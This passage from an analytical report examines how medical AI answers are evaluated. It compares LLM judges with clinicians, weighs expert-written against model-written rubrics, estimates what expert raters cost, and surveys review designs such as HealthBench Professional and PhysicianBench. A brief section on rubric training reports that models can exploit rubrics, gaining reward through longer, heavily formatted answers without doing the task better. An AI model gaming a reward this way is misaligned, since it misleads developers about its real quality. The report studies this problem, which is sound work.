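In the MedHELM study, Bedi and colleagues averaged the scores of a "jury" of three models and compared the averages with clinicians' scores for 56 texts. They concluded that the jury could substitute for clinicians because its agreement with them, 0.47, was higher than the clinicians' average agreement with one another. The table includes BERTScore, which measures how similar a text is in meaning to a reference text.

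| Agreement with clinicians (intraclass correlation) | All 56 texts | Clinical notes | Answers to patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury of three models | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| BERTScore | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Other clinicians | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The sample is too small to support the conclusion, since the 95% confidence interval for the jury's agreement score of 0.47 runs from 0.10 to 0.69. On clinical notes, the jury agreed with clinicians less than the clinicians agreed with one another. BERTScore, which measures text similarity and doesn't check whether a statement is true, also slightly exceeded the clinicians' overall figure, so exceeding that figure is weak evidence of medical judgment.

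Averaging can also make a judge look better than it is. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, warns that a judge's agreement with the average of several experts can exceed the experts' agreement with one another even if the judge is no better than they are. Suppose any two equally skilled experts' scores correlate at 0.43. A third such expert's scores would correlate more strongly with the average of the first two:

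0.43 / √((1 + 0.43) / 2) ≈ 0.51

An average of several models' scores, like the MedHELM jury's, can gain from the same effect.

Zheng and colleagues made a much larger comparison, with 82,500 decisions on whether a response met a criterion. They measured agreement with macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria. Agreement between two groups of physicians averaged 0.77. Agreement with the two groups averaged 0.76 for GPT-5.1 and 0.78 for Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model, which reached 0.83 after training on about 52,000 decisions by physicians. Although GPT-5.1 agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, it was much stricter, marking only 37% of criteria as met while the physician groups marked 51% and 54%.

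The best evidence for LLM judges comes from *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026). A jury of models matched the original expert panels' scores more closely than second human panels did, and made severe errors less often. The second panels rescored only 30 cases, but the result suggests that a jury of models can agree with an expert panel at least as well as another human panel can.

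### Agreement and rare serious errors

Suppose a judge and two experts rate 1,000 explanations, ten of which contain a dangerous error. The experts agree on 85% of all verdicts and both catch all ten errors. The judge agrees with each expert on 88% of the other 990 explanations but passes all ten dangerous ones. Its agreement with each expert is:

(0.88 × 990) / 1,000 ≈ 87%

The judge agrees with the experts more often than the experts agree with each other, but it catches none of the dangerous errors. Those errors appear in only 1% of the explanations, so missing all of them lowers its agreement with the experts by less than one percentage point.

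Perfect agreement can be just as uninformative. *MedCaseAgent* (2026) compared an LLM judge with clinicians on whether reports of rare diseases contained invented material. All 30 pairs of ratings fell into the same category. The agreement expected by chance is therefore also 100%, which makes kappa 0 divided by 0, or undefined. The ratings can't show whether the judge can tell sound reports from flawed ones or gives every report the same verdict.

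A small sample often contains no serious errors. If 1% of explanations have one, a random sample of 30 has none about 74% of the time (0.99³⁰). A developer would need about 300 explanations for a 95% chance of including at least one with a serious error, and about 10,000 to collect 100 such explanations.

Planting serious errors in sound explanations is more practical, as long as the errors resemble those that models make. A judge may then turn out to be better than the experts. Cecil and Freedman's LLM judge, for example, caught far more errors than a single human reader did. But the developer has to measure the catch rate directly, because a judge that catches serious errors and one that misses them could have the same average agreement.

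### Training on expert-written and model-written rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues tested whether a rubric has to come from an expert to be useful for training. They trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a small Alibaba model, on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested them on 1,000 others. GPT-4o-mini assigned the rewards. For the versions trained with rubrics, it read the criteria and gave one overall score instead of adding up points.

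| What the judge used to set the reward | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| Question and response only | 23.9% |
| Reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Gunjal and colleagues consider the last two results comparable. The score was 3.9 points lower without the reference answers, so they seem to have supplied much of what the human-written criteria contained. An expert might therefore contribute as much by approving a good answer as by writing criteria.

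However, the HealthBench score comes from physicians' rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini applied those as well. An error that no criterion covered could go unpenalized in both training and testing. A physician would have to read the trained models' answers to find out whether one version made more such errors than another.

Model-written criteria can differ a lot from those that people write. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that rubrics a model wrote without seeing examples shared little wording with HealthBench's human-written ones and were only moderately similar in meaning. Different criteria may still reward most of the same answers, which would explain the close scores in the table. According to *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), models' criteria were often generic and limited to what the prompt or the response explicitly mentioned, so such criteria are unlikely to catch an important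 omission.

Expert approval of a model-written rubric is weak evidence that it captures expert judgment. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), graders wrote their own rubrics and gave their own scores before seeing a model's. They rated every model-written rubric acceptable or mainly acceptable, but the automated scores had a rank correlation of only 0.54 with human scores. Experts may accept a rubric because it seems plausible, as they may with an explanation.

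Methods for writing rubrics automatically are improving. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) had a model draft several rubrics, choose the one that best separated sample responses, and then add missing criteria and remove poor ones. Scores from these rubrics aligned with those from expert-written rubrics 9% better than scores from the best alternative method did. Training on the rubrics also improved HealthBench performance by 4.5% over the strongest competing method. The training comparison was with other model-written rubrics, so it doesn't show whether expert-written ones would have worked better.

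Models can also learn to exploit a rubric. In *Autorubric* (2026), a small model trained on expert-curated criteria for following instructions improved for three passes through the data, then declined. Its score on separate prompts peaked at 0.795, up from 0.756, but this may overstate the improvement because the researchers used the same prompts to choose the best version. The decline alone doesn't prove that the model was exploiting the criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes longer answers and heavier formatting as a common way for models to gain reward without doing the task better. Training on attorneys' comparisons could encourage this too, since length strongly affected their choices.

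### Generalists with an expert's rubric

Gunjal and colleagues recommend criteria that a rater can apply without specialist knowledge. Most of the warfarin rubric meets that standard, because any careful reader can see whether an explanation mentions bleeding or paracetamol. But the reader still has to recognize that "your blood may take longer to clot" is a warning about bleeding.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), a study of text labelling, suggests that careful generalists can do this kind of work on clear cases. It compared subject-matter experts, attentive non-experts, crowdworkers and language models on the same texts. When the models largely agreed on a text, the experts agreed with one another 93% of the time, and the attentive non-experts agreed about as often. The crowdworkers agreed much less often, so care seems to have mattered more than expertise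 on these texts. When the models disagreed, the experts' agreement fell to 60%.

A developer could use this pattern to divide the work. Several models would apply the rubric first, generalists would check the criteria on which the models agreed, and experts would decide the rest. This could save experts a lot of time on the clear criteria, but it would not catch the advice about vitamin K, because the models and generalists would all correctly mark the four warfarin criteria as met.

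## What expert ratings cost

Saving experts' time is worthwhile only if that time is expensive. AI developers often hire experts by the hour through recruiting companies. Mercor, one of the largest, supplies physicians, lawyers, scientists and other specialists. Its listings show the pay it offers, but the average worker may earn less than the listed rate, and developers pay more.

### Advertised rates

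Mercor keeps standing job listings for whole professions, such as *Medical Expert (M.D./D.O.)* and *Legal Expert (J.D./LL.B.)*, and posts others for single projects. Physicians hired through *Emergency Medicine Expert* write clinical scenarios and evaluate a model's answers. Clinicians hired through *Disease-Area Clinician* write and critique rubrics about drugs. Lawyers write test tasks and rubrics under *Legal Expert*, and review leases and similar documents under *Attorney / Legal Expert (Real Estate / Energy)*.

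Others advertise this work too. The widest pay range for physicians is in *Physician Expert Network*, a posting for Mercor by the recruiter 24-Mag. In *Legal AI Trainer, $150-$200/hour* (2026), LinkedIn seeks senior US attorneys for its own marketplace. gadallon quotes a Mercor listing for biologists in *Is Mercor the Future of the (White Collar) Gig Economy?*, and PYMNTS repeats rates that Bloomberg found in recruiters' listings.

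| Work | Source | Advertised pay per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians, all specialties | 24-Mag | $110–250 |
| Physicians, all specialties | Mercor | $115–150 |
| Emergency physicians | Mercor | $130–180 |
| Clinicians writing rubrics about drugs | Mercor | $150–230 |
| Lawyers, all fields | Mercor | $100–150 |
| Lawyers writing test tasks and rubrics | Mercor | $70–90 |
| Energy and property lawyers | Mercor | $50–150 |
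| Senior attorneys | LinkedIn | $150–200 |
| Civil rights attorneys | PYMNTS | up to $400 |
| Biotech scientists | Mercor | $110–125 |
| Biology PhDs with laboratory experience | gadallon | $60–80 |
| Condensed matter physicists | PYMNTS | up to $170 |

AI training listings offer civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour, more than twice what most of the other legal listings offer. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* cautions that such listings don't show how common the work is or how steadily contractors can get it.

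### Reported averages

Published figures for Mercor's average hourly pay range from $86 to about $125. Fortune (2026) found $86 on the company's website in January, and EconoTimes gives $110 for October. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish report, found $111 on Mercor's page for experts. It also reports that Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, told the magazine Fast Company that the average was about $125. Mercor's home page lists an average contracted rate of $90.

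These figures may average different things, such as contracts in one case and paid hours in another, so they don't show that pay rose during 2026. They also mix professions. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) reports that Mercor's experts cover comedy, sports and wine as well as medicine and law.

Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* estimates that AI trainers earn an average of $31 an hour, based on job sites in early 2026. It lists $12 to $25 an hour for entry-level work, including generalist rating of AI answers, and $75 to $200 or more for credentialed experts. Mercor's *What is an AI Trainer?* lists $25 to $50 for comparing answers and explaining the choice. A generalist who has to justify each rating in writing may therefore cost twice as much as one who only picks a score.

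Job titles are a poor guide to pay. ZipRecruiter's *Ai Training Expert Jobs (NOW HIRING)* reports average pay of $40.50 an hour for an "AI training expert" in June 2026, with most earning between $28.61 and $47.84. Mercor advertises far higher pay for licensed professionals, so most of these "experts" are probably not physicians or lawyers.

### What workers say they earn

Dagens PS relays two experts' accounts from Fast Company. Luca Sessini, an Italian lawyer, said his legal projects start at about $80 an hour. Arshom Foroutan, a physician, said Mercor's hourly pay matched his medical pay and that working there full-time would double his income. EconoTimes describes a radiologist who made about as much in one hour as another data contractor made in a week.

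Other workers report earning much less. According to Dagens PS, the Finnish broadcaster Yle found a company promising Swedish-speaking data workers at least €26 an hour, while workers on LinkedIn described earning as little as €3. People on Reddit complain about unpaid tests and about interviews that lead to no work. Unpaid time lowers the real hourly rate. For example, a lawyer who spends three unpaid hours on tests and then works ten hours at $100 an hour earns about $77 an hour overall.

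These accounts come from people who chose to speak to a reporter or post online, so they can't show what a typical rater earns.

### Scarcity, credentials and cheating

Foody told Fast Company that AI companies want three to four times as many experts as Mercor can supply. He sells access to experts, so he benefits if customers think they are scarce. Mercor also tells physicians and lawyers who join its pool that they may wait several months for a project, which seems inconsistent with a general shortage. The shortage may be limited to particular specialties, since a developer who needs a pediatric cardiologist can't use a dermatologist.

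Mercor's *How To Earn Money Training AI Models Remotely (2026)* attributes experts' higher pay to the limited supply of credentialed reviewers and the serious consequences of mistakes in their fields. Physicians can also find well-paid work elsewhere. If Foroutan's case is typical, a developer has to pay them roughly what a hospital does.

Mercor's general medical listing requires board certification and an active, unrestricted licence, but it also welcomes final-year residents and fellows, so some "physician" raters may still be in training. The company checks applicants' licences and backgrounds, and an AI system interviews them. Lawyers need a law degree and a current licence. Raters who prove they are qualified in these ways may still not read carefully.

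In a Wall Street Journal story that Mint carried, a Mercor spokeswoman said the company had caught some of its expert contractors using AI to do their critiques of AI work. The story doesn't give the number of contractors caught. Mercor requires contractors to install time-tracking software, partly to prevent this.

A rater who secretly uses a language model may catch as many errors as one who doesn't, or more. In the study by Cecil and Freedman, GPT-5 caught about three times as many as a single human reader. But the developer pays $150 an hour for a rating it could have gotten directly from the model, and it loses the independent opinion it wanted. If the developer uses such ratings to test an LLM judge, the judge's apparent agreement with experts may partly be agreement with another model.

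Policing cheating can also cost honest workers money. Dagens PS reports that one worker, who denied cheating, wrote on Trustpilot that a company had closed their account without paying them for $3,000 of work.

### What whole studies cost

Yang and colleagues value the attorneys' time in JudgmentBench, their comparison of rubrics and pairwise choices, at $48,500. They didn't spend that amount, because 11 of the 51 attorneys worked for free through their law firms. They counted the firm attorneys' time at $1,000 an hour and the other attorneys' time at $125. The total of 242 hours and 15 minutes implies roughly this split:

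| Attorneys | Number | Hours | Imputed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| From law firms, at $1,000 an hour | 11 | 21 | $20,800 |
| From Snorkel AI, a data company, at $125 an hour | 40 | 221 | $27,700 |
| Total | 51 | 242 | $48,500 |

The firm attorneys account for 9% of the hours and 43% of the $48,500 total value. At $125 an hour for everyone, the total would be about $30,300, with the median rubric score costing about $10 and the median pairwise comparison about $4. The $48,500 excludes the cost of writing the rubrics, which Harvey supplied.

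Experts for the Allen Institute's study were much cheaper. Hwang and colleagues hired them through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, at an average of $31 an hour. Ranking three long reports took an expert 45 to 50 minutes, which works out to $23 to $26 in pay. Two experts ranked the reports for each of 200 questions, so pay for this part of the study came to about $9,300 to $10,300.

When the experts also judged relevance, coverage and citations, rating a set of three reports took 90 minutes and cost about $47. The 45 questions rated this way add about $2,100. These totals leave out Upwork's fees, the researchers' time and the follow-up tests.

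Four of those five experts had doctorates, yet they earned the same as an average AI trainer. Chen and colleagues paid medically educated raters on Prolific only $12 an hour. By contrast, The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* describes a project that paid at least 300 people $100 an hour to answer science questions for OpenAI. Each answer took about two hours and so cost about $200, though writing an answer is harder than rating one. Hourly pay therefore depends on the task and the hiring channel as well as on expertise.

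### The cost of each error caught

In the invented case of 1,000 explanations, 200 are flawed, of which the generalist catches 40 and the expert 120. Suppose each rater spends ten minutes per explanation, or about 167 hours on all 1,000. Ten minutes is about twice as long as attorneys needed to score a legal document with a rubric, but less than the roughly 15 minutes the Allen Institute's experts spent on each report. Suppose also that the generalist earns $24 an hour, near the top of the entry-level range, and the expert earns $150.

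| | Generalist | Expert | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per explanation | $4 | $25 | $21 |
| Total cost | $4,000 | $25,000 | $21,000 |
| Errors caught | 40 | 120 | 80 |
| Cost per error caught | $100 | $208 | $263 |

The last figure is the cost of catching each additional error. A developer who switches from the generalist to the expert pays $21,000 more and catches 80 more errors, or about $263 per error.

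The result depends heavily on the expert's pay. At $72 an hour, the expert would cost $100 per error caught, the same as the generalist. At the Allen Institute's rate of $31 an hour, the expert would cost $43 per error, though nobody has shown that experts paid that rate catch as many errors as those who earn $150.

As models improve and make fewer errors, developers will also pay more for each error that raters find. If only 20 of the 1,000 explanations were flawed, the raters would take just as long to read them, but the generalist would catch four flaws at $1,000 each, and the expert would catch 12 at about $2,083 each.

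The developer pays more than the rater earns. According to Sacra, an investment research firm, contractors receive 60% to 70% of Mercor's gross revenue, so a customer pays roughly $214 to $250 an hour for an expert who earns $150. If the markup is the same for generalists, the cost per error rises by the same proportion for both groups.

### When the cheaper catch is the worse purchase

The generalist catches only 40 of the 200 errors, at the low price of $100 each. The other 160 remain in the explanations, and the developer can't get the generalist to catch them at the same price.

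Whether the expert is worth the extra money depends on what a missed error costs. Call that cost L, and add it to the pay for each missed error:

total cost with the generalist = $4,000 + 160 × L

total cost with the expert = $25,000 + 80 × L

The two totals are equal when L is about $263. If each missed error costs $1,000, for example in complaints and corrections, the generalist's total is $164,000 and the expert's is $105,000. If each costs $150, the generalist is cheaper, at $28,000 compared with $37,000. Below $100, hiring even the generalist costs more than the errors this would prevent. False alarms don't affect the choice between the two raters, because both reject 80 sound explanations.

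This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. If generalists mostly catch wrong dates and citations while experts also catch dangerous drug interactions, catching the 80 additional errors could matter far more than catching the first 40.

Hiring more generalists is not always cheaper than hiring an expert. Five generalists would cost $20,000. If we rejected every explanation that any of them flagged, that would be $149 per error caught, assuming they make their mistakes independently. This is less than the expert charges, but the rule would also reject 328 sound explanations. If the generalists shared a misconception behind half the flaws, the cost would rise to $217 per error. Coming close to the expert would take 25 generalists and cost $100,000.

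The generalist's low cost per error matters most when a developer only needs examples of errors and has plenty of explanations to search. For $12,000, a generalist could read 3,000 explanations and find 120 flawed ones. An expert would charge more than twice as much to find that many. But the generalist would find only errors that a generalist can recognize, so a model trained to avoid them might keep making the ones generalists miss.

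### Screening before expert review

A developer could have the generalist read everything and pay the expert to review only what the generalist flags. The generalist flags 120 explanations, 40 flawed and 80 sound. The expert's review costs $3,000, bringing the total to $7,000 instead of $25,000.

Most of the saving comes from the 720 sound explanations that the expert doesn't have to read, but the expert also never sees the 160 flawed ones that the generalist passed. At best, the expert confirms all 40 of the generalist's correct flags, or 24 if they recognize only the usual 60%. False alarms drop from 80 to about eight if the expert wrongly rejects 10% of the sound explanations they review.

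The screen therefore needs a high catch rate. The table below gives a range for each plan, from an expert who recognizes 60% of the flagged errors to one who recognizes them all. It assumes the language model has a 67% catch rate, like GPT-5 in Cecil and Freedman's second test, and a 15% false alarm rate, like the judge Lasik and colleagues tested. It leaves out the cost of running the model.

| Who decides what the expert reads | Explanations the expert reads | Total cost | Errors caught | Cost per error caught |
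|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, the expert reads all | 1,000 | $25,000 | 120 | $208 |
| One generalist | 120 | $7,000 | 24–40 | $175–292 |
| Any one of five generalists | 462 | $31,550 | 81–134 | $235–391 |
| A language model | 254 | $6,350 | 80–134 | $47–79 |

Paying five generalists to screen explanations and then reviewing their many false alarms costs more than having the expert read everything. The language model does best by far, but its two rates come from different studies of medical answers, and either could be worse on other explanations.

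Any screen can also miss a whole class of errors without the developer noticing. To check for this, the expert could read a random 100 of the 880 explanations that the generalist passed, which would cost $2,500. About 18 would be flawed, and the expert would catch about 11 of them, at roughly $229 each. That is only slightly more per error than having the expert read everything, and the developer would learn that the generalist was passing many flawed explanations.

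## How AI companies and clinical studies organize expert review

Some developers and researchers hire experts to judge a model's answers directly. Others have experts write or check a test, which a language model or a computer program then uses to score the answers.

### Experts who write and check the test

OpenAI released HealthBench Professional in April 2026 as a harder successor to HealthBench. It tests how well models answer health professionals' questions about patient care, documentation and medical research. *InclusionMed* (InclusionMed Collaboration, 2026) left the original HealthBench out of a combined medical index because the benchmark no longer separates the leading models well.

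OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a summary of OpenAI's paper for health professionals, describes three phases of physician work on each case, which starts with a conversation between a physician and a chatbot. That physician first writes a rubric for the conversation and gives a rating from 1 to 7. Another physician then checks that the case is realistic, that it is difficult enough, and that the rubric is sound. In the last phase, a physician resolves ambiguities and confirms that the case is clinically accurate. At least three physicians work on every case, and 190 physicians from 50 countries contributed.

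OpenAI chose 525 cases from 15,079 candidates, favouring hard ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that hard conversations are 3.5 times as common in the test as they would otherwise be. Physicians were trying to make the model fail in about a third of the cases. A low score therefore doesn't mean a model gives equally poor answers in everyday use.

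These physicians check the rubrics, but GPT-5.4, which is also one of the models OpenAI tested, grades the answers. In the main comparisons, each model answers every case eight times, which makes 4,200 answers per model. At five minutes per answer, a physician would need 350 hours to grade one model, which would cost about $52,500 at $150 an hour.

Successive reviews can remove many mistakes from a rubric. Suppose a physician writes rubrics containing 100 mistakes, and two other physicians, a reviewer and then an adjudicator, each catch 60% of the mistakes that remain. The reviewer leaves 40 and the adjudicator leaves 16. But if half of the original mistakes come from a belief that all three physicians share, those 50 go uncaught along with 8 of the others, leaving 58.

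OpenAI also had physicians with matching specialties answer the cases themselves, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. They scored 43.7 out of 100, while GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's version for health professionals. The gap was 8 points on patient care (42.7 and 51.0) and 32 points on documentation (32.1 and 64.1). As with ClinConsensus, the physicians may have lost points for mentioning less, especially on documentation.

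For *PhysicianBench*, Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues (2026) had physicians check a partly built test. The test is based on 100 real cases in which a primary care physician asked a specialist for written advice. The AI system has to read the patient's record, decide what to do, place orders and write a note explaining the plan. The researchers used a language model to help draft each case's instructions and solution, along with 670 scoring checkpoints in total.

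Eleven Stanford physicians with 5 to 12 years' experience then reviewed the drafts. One physician worked through a checklist for each task, looking for unclear instructions, faulty reasoning, omissions, dangers to the patient and mismatches with the record. The physician had to explain every objection in writing. A language model turned the objections into proposed edits, and a physician approved or rejected each edit after seeing the original and edited text. Rejected edits went back for another round.

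A session took about 20 minutes per task, and tasks needed at least two rounds on average. If every round took 20 minutes, the 100 tasks required at least 67 hours, which would cost about $10,000 at $150 an hour.

The reviewers had to confirm that the draft matched the specialist's advice, which takes less specialized knowledge than giving it. But none of the 11 reviewers came from a department of dermatology, gynecology, otolaryngology or urology, and 12 of the tasks belong to those fields. An internist might not notice that a draft misstated a urologist's advice. The approval screen also directs attention to the edits, so a mistake that nobody objected to in the initial review could easily go uncorrected.

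Such mistakes will matter more as models improve. GPT-5.5 completed 46% of tasks, the best result in Liu and colleagues' May 2026 paper, and the InclusionMed Collaboration later measured 62% for Claude Fable 5.1. If five of the 100 tasks had a checkpoint that no correct answer could pass, a perfect model would score 95%, and a developer might mistake the missing 5% for model errors.

Experts can also vote on individual criteria. *MedDialogRubrics* (Gong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by the Chinese technology company Ant Group of whether a chatbot asks a simulated patient the questions a doctor would need answered. Language models wrote the criteria from medical guidelines. Three experts then voted separately to keep or delete each one and could suggest changes to the wording. A criterion stayed if at least two voted to keep it.

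The final set has more than 60,000 criteria, so the experts cast at least 180,000 votes, which would take at least 1,000 hours at 20 seconds each. The two-vote rule seldom removes a good criterion, but it leaves some bad ones in. For example, if three experts vote independently, and each recognizes 60% of bad criteria and wrongly votes to delete 10% of good ones, the rule removes about 3% of the good criteria and leaves in about 35% of the bad ones.

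| Rule | Bad criteria deleted | Good criteria deleted |
|---|---|---|
| One expert decides | 60% | 10% |
| Two of three must vote to keep | 65% | 3% |
| All three must vote to keep | 94% | 27% |

Voting on existing criteria is a poor way to find missing ones. If the list for a patient with headaches omits a stiff neck, which can be a sign of meningitis, experts cannot vote on it. They could mention it in a comment, but Gong and colleagues describe the comments as revisions to criteria already on the list.

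### Experts who judge the answers

To evaluate Med-PaLM 2, its 2023 medical model, Google had experts judge answers to medical questions. Gong and colleagues describe nine physician-validated scales for rating the answers and a set of questions designed to expose the model's weaknesses.

OpenAI has physicians judge answers on a much larger scale. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the company's network of more than 260 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties. Physicians have reviewed over 700,000 example responses for accuracy, clarity, completeness, caution and usefulness. If the current network did all of this work, each physician averaged about 2,700 responses. OpenAI doesn't say how many physicians saw each response, so it is hard to judge from the total how reliable the reviews are.

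OpenAI had physicians write answers to health questions without AI and without a time limit. A separate panel then compared these answers with those from several models, reviewing 3,500 responses. The panel rated answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, the model available to free users, above the physicians' answers. It also found that the model missed warning signs or failed to ask for needed context less often than the physicians did.

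These results are useful because the panel looked for specific faults as well as rating overall qualities. However, OpenAI doesn't say whether the panel knew which answers came from a model, which could have biased the ratings. OpenAI also gives no independent count of the errors, so the 700,000 reviews and the 3,500 responses in the comparison can't be used to calculate the share of errors the reviewers caught.

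John Snow Labs, a smaller company, used a blind comparison to test its own medical models against GPT-4o, a now outdated OpenAI model. In *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues (2025) had doctors compare the models' answers, shown in random order, on accuracy, clinical relevance and conciseness. Doctors could prefer one answer, call the two equal or reject both.

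The panel had three members: a professor of pathophysiology with 25 years of clinical experience, a cancer and blood specialist with three years, and a neurologist with one. On accuracy in clinical summaries, the doctors preferred the company's small model 47% of the time and GPT-4o 25%. They rated the two equal in 22% of cases and rejected both in the remaining 6% or so.

The option to reject both answers is useful because a doctor who has to choose may pick the less dangerous of two bad ones. But the result doesn't show how many errors either model made. A doctor could prefer an answer with one mistake to one with three, or choose between two correct answers because one seemed more precise.

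Three of the four authors work for John Snow Labs, and the paper describes the doctors first as external hires with no exposure to the models and later as employees. Blinding reduces the risk that the doctors favoured the company on purpose, but it can't remove bias from the choice of test cases, which the same doctors helped prepare. An outside panel with its own cases would provide stronger evidence.

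### Which judgments affect training

It matters whether a company uses expert judgments for evaluation alone, because training can reward the flaws that experts overlook.

OpenAI says in general terms that its physicians' feedback becomes rubrics and criteria for measuring models, and that it also "informs how ChatGPT responds to health questions". This leaves open whether a physician's verdict ever serves directly as a reward, or whether researchers read the results and decide what to change. HealthBench Professional is an example of the first use, since physicians wrote it as a test.

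The doctors on the John Snow Labs panel only prepared cases and evaluated answers. The PhysicianBench reviewers and the MedDialogRubrics experts also worked on tests. But developers can train models on a published test, even if it was not meant for that. Gunjal and colleagues, for example, trained small models on HealthBench conversations, using rewards based on its physicians' rubrics. OpenAI has also published HealthBench Professional, and a developer who trained on its rubrics would need new cases to tell whether the model had improved or had only learned what these physicians reward.

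### The designs side by side

The table includes a study by Babun and Oluş of chatbot answers about sedation, which used two separate methods.

| Design | Experts | Experts per item | What they do | How disputes end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 190 physicians | At least 3, in turn | Write and check cases and rubrics | A physician decides in the last phase |
| OpenAI's comparison of answers | Separate physician panel | Not stated | Rate physicians' and models' answers | Not stated |
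| PhysicianBench | 11 physicians | 1 at the initial review | Check tasks against a checklist | Revision until a physician approves every edit |
| MedDialogRubrics | 3 experts | 3, separately | Vote to keep or delete criteria | Majority vote |
| CLEVER | 3 doctors | 3 on a shared set of 100 cases | Choose between two answers, blind | "Neutral" and "none" avoid forced choices |
| Sedation study, scores | 10 anesthesiologists | 10, separately | Score answers from 1 to 5, blind | Average score |
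| Sedation study, checklist and false statements | 2 reviewers | 2, separately | Look for ten safety items and for false statements | Discussion, for false statements |

### One reviewer or several

Before OpenAI released ChatGPT for Clinicians, doctors tried it in their everyday work. The Decoder reports that they tested 6,924 conversations and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate. If there was one rating per conversation, about 28 responses did not receive that rating.

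That figure depends on how many errors a doctor notices during a working day. In Cecil and Freedman's study, a single reader caught about 20% of the errors in medical answers. If the doctors who tested OpenAI's product caught the same share and raised no false alarms, about 2% of the responses were flawed, or 138 instead of 28. If they caught 60%, the share of flawed responses would be 0.7%.

Adding reviewers helps only if the review process uses what each one finds. Suppose ten physicians each have an independent 10% chance of noticing a subtle but dangerous error. There is a 65% chance that at least one of them will notice it. If one physician then rates the answer 1 and the other nine rate it 5, the average is 4.6, and the answer still looks excellent. Sending every low score to another expert would catch the error.

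Physicians in the later phases of HealthBench Professional review in turn and see what the author wrote, so they may accept the author's view of the case. Physicians in Cecil and Freedman's study often changed their verdicts after reading someone else's comments. Having three physicians write rubrics independently would reveal more omissions, but it would take much more time, and someone would have to merge the rubrics.

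### An overall score or a search for errors

Babun and Oluş (2026) used both methods on the same 90 answers in *Identification of quality and safety concerns in AI chatbot responses*. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot 30 common patient questions about sedation. The answers date from January 2025, so they don't show how current chatbots perform.

Ten anesthesiologists with at least five years of sedation experience scored every answer from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (highly appropriate), without knowing which chatbot had written it. Two reviewers also checked every answer for ten safety items, such as fasting before sedation, not driving afterwards and symptoms that need medical attention.

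| | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 5 | 2.89 | 4.01 | 4.73 |
| Safety items missing | 81% | 75% | 69% |

Gemini's answers received nearly perfect scores but mentioned only about three of the ten safety items on average. The anesthesiologists evidently did not mark answers down much for omissions, or they thought most of them were reasonable.

Many of the omissions were probably reasonable. The checklist had the same ten items for every question, so an answer about anxiety lost credit if it didn't mention driving. Babun and Oluş acknowledge that this strictness may have raised the omission rates. The 69% is therefore not an error rate, and the average of 4.73 doesn't show that patients learned everything they needed to know. A separate checklist for each question, like the case-specific rubrics in HealthBench Professional, would distinguish harmful omissions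 from harmless ones.

The two reviewers also searched for false or unsupported statements. They found a minor problem in 84 answers, a moderate one in two and a major one in none. The flag rate is 96% if every problem counts and 2% if only moderate and major problems count. The rates differ so much because minor problems included answers that were generally accurate but simplified or incomplete. A developer who saw only the 96% figure would badly misjudge these chatbots.

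The choice of criteria has a similar effect on tests that a model grades. The InclusionMed Collaboration sorted 2,331 rubric items and checkpoints by what they assess. About 52% concern medical accuracy, 13% completeness and 9% safety. A safety error can also violate an accuracy criterion, so the 9% doesn't mean the tests neglect safety. But because so few criteria address safety directly, an overall score gives little sign of a safety problem unless those criteria carry more points.

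### Expert opinion or checking sources

An expert who reads only the explanation cannot detect some errors. In one PhysicianBench task, a 69-year-old woman had secondary adrenal insufficiency, in which the adrenal glands make too little cortisol because they don't get the normal signal from the pituitary gland. Claude Opus 4.6 misread a high blood test result and concluded that the glands themselves had failed. It recommended fludrocortisone, a hormone drug she did not need that could raise her blood pressure.

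An endocrinologist might catch that mistake by reading the note. Opus 4.6 also wrote that she needed an urgent cardiology referral but never placed the order. Even an expert couldn't discover the missing order from the note, but the test found it because a program can search the patient-record system for new orders.

In another error, reported by Liu and colleagues, Opus 4.6 described a patient as not taking a type of stomach-acid drug, although the record listed pantoprazole, a drug of that type. A reviewer without medical training could have caught this using the record and a list of drug names, but even an experienced physician could not have caught it from the note alone.

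OpenAI had three doctors independently name the correct sources for 355 examples. The Decoder reports that ChatGPT for Clinicians cited those sources more often than human doctors did. This tests whether the model finds the right literature, but an answer can cite the right paper and misreport its result, so someone still has to compare the claim with the text.

CLEVER instructed doctors to use current literature and guidelines as well as their own knowledge. This should catch more outdated beliefs than relying on memory alone, if the doctors look things up. A developer could find out whether they do by requiring a link or quotation for each disputed claim, which would also let another reviewer check the verdict quickly.

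### Which designs publish agreement figures

Babun and Oluş publish agreement figures for the two reviewers but not for the ten anesthesiologists. The reviewers had a kappa of 0.90 on the safety items, where they only had to decide whether an answer mentioned something. On the severity of false statements, they agreed on 87 of 90 answers but had a kappa of 0.67, because nearly all the answers fell into one category. For the anesthesiologists, Babun and Oluş planned to calculate Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently a group's scores rise and fall together, but they give no value.

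Kocaman and colleagues measured agreement among the three doctors by having all of them judge 100 of the 500 cases. To measure each doctor's own consistency, they also had the doctors judge a set of questions again after two weeks, without seeing their earlier choices.

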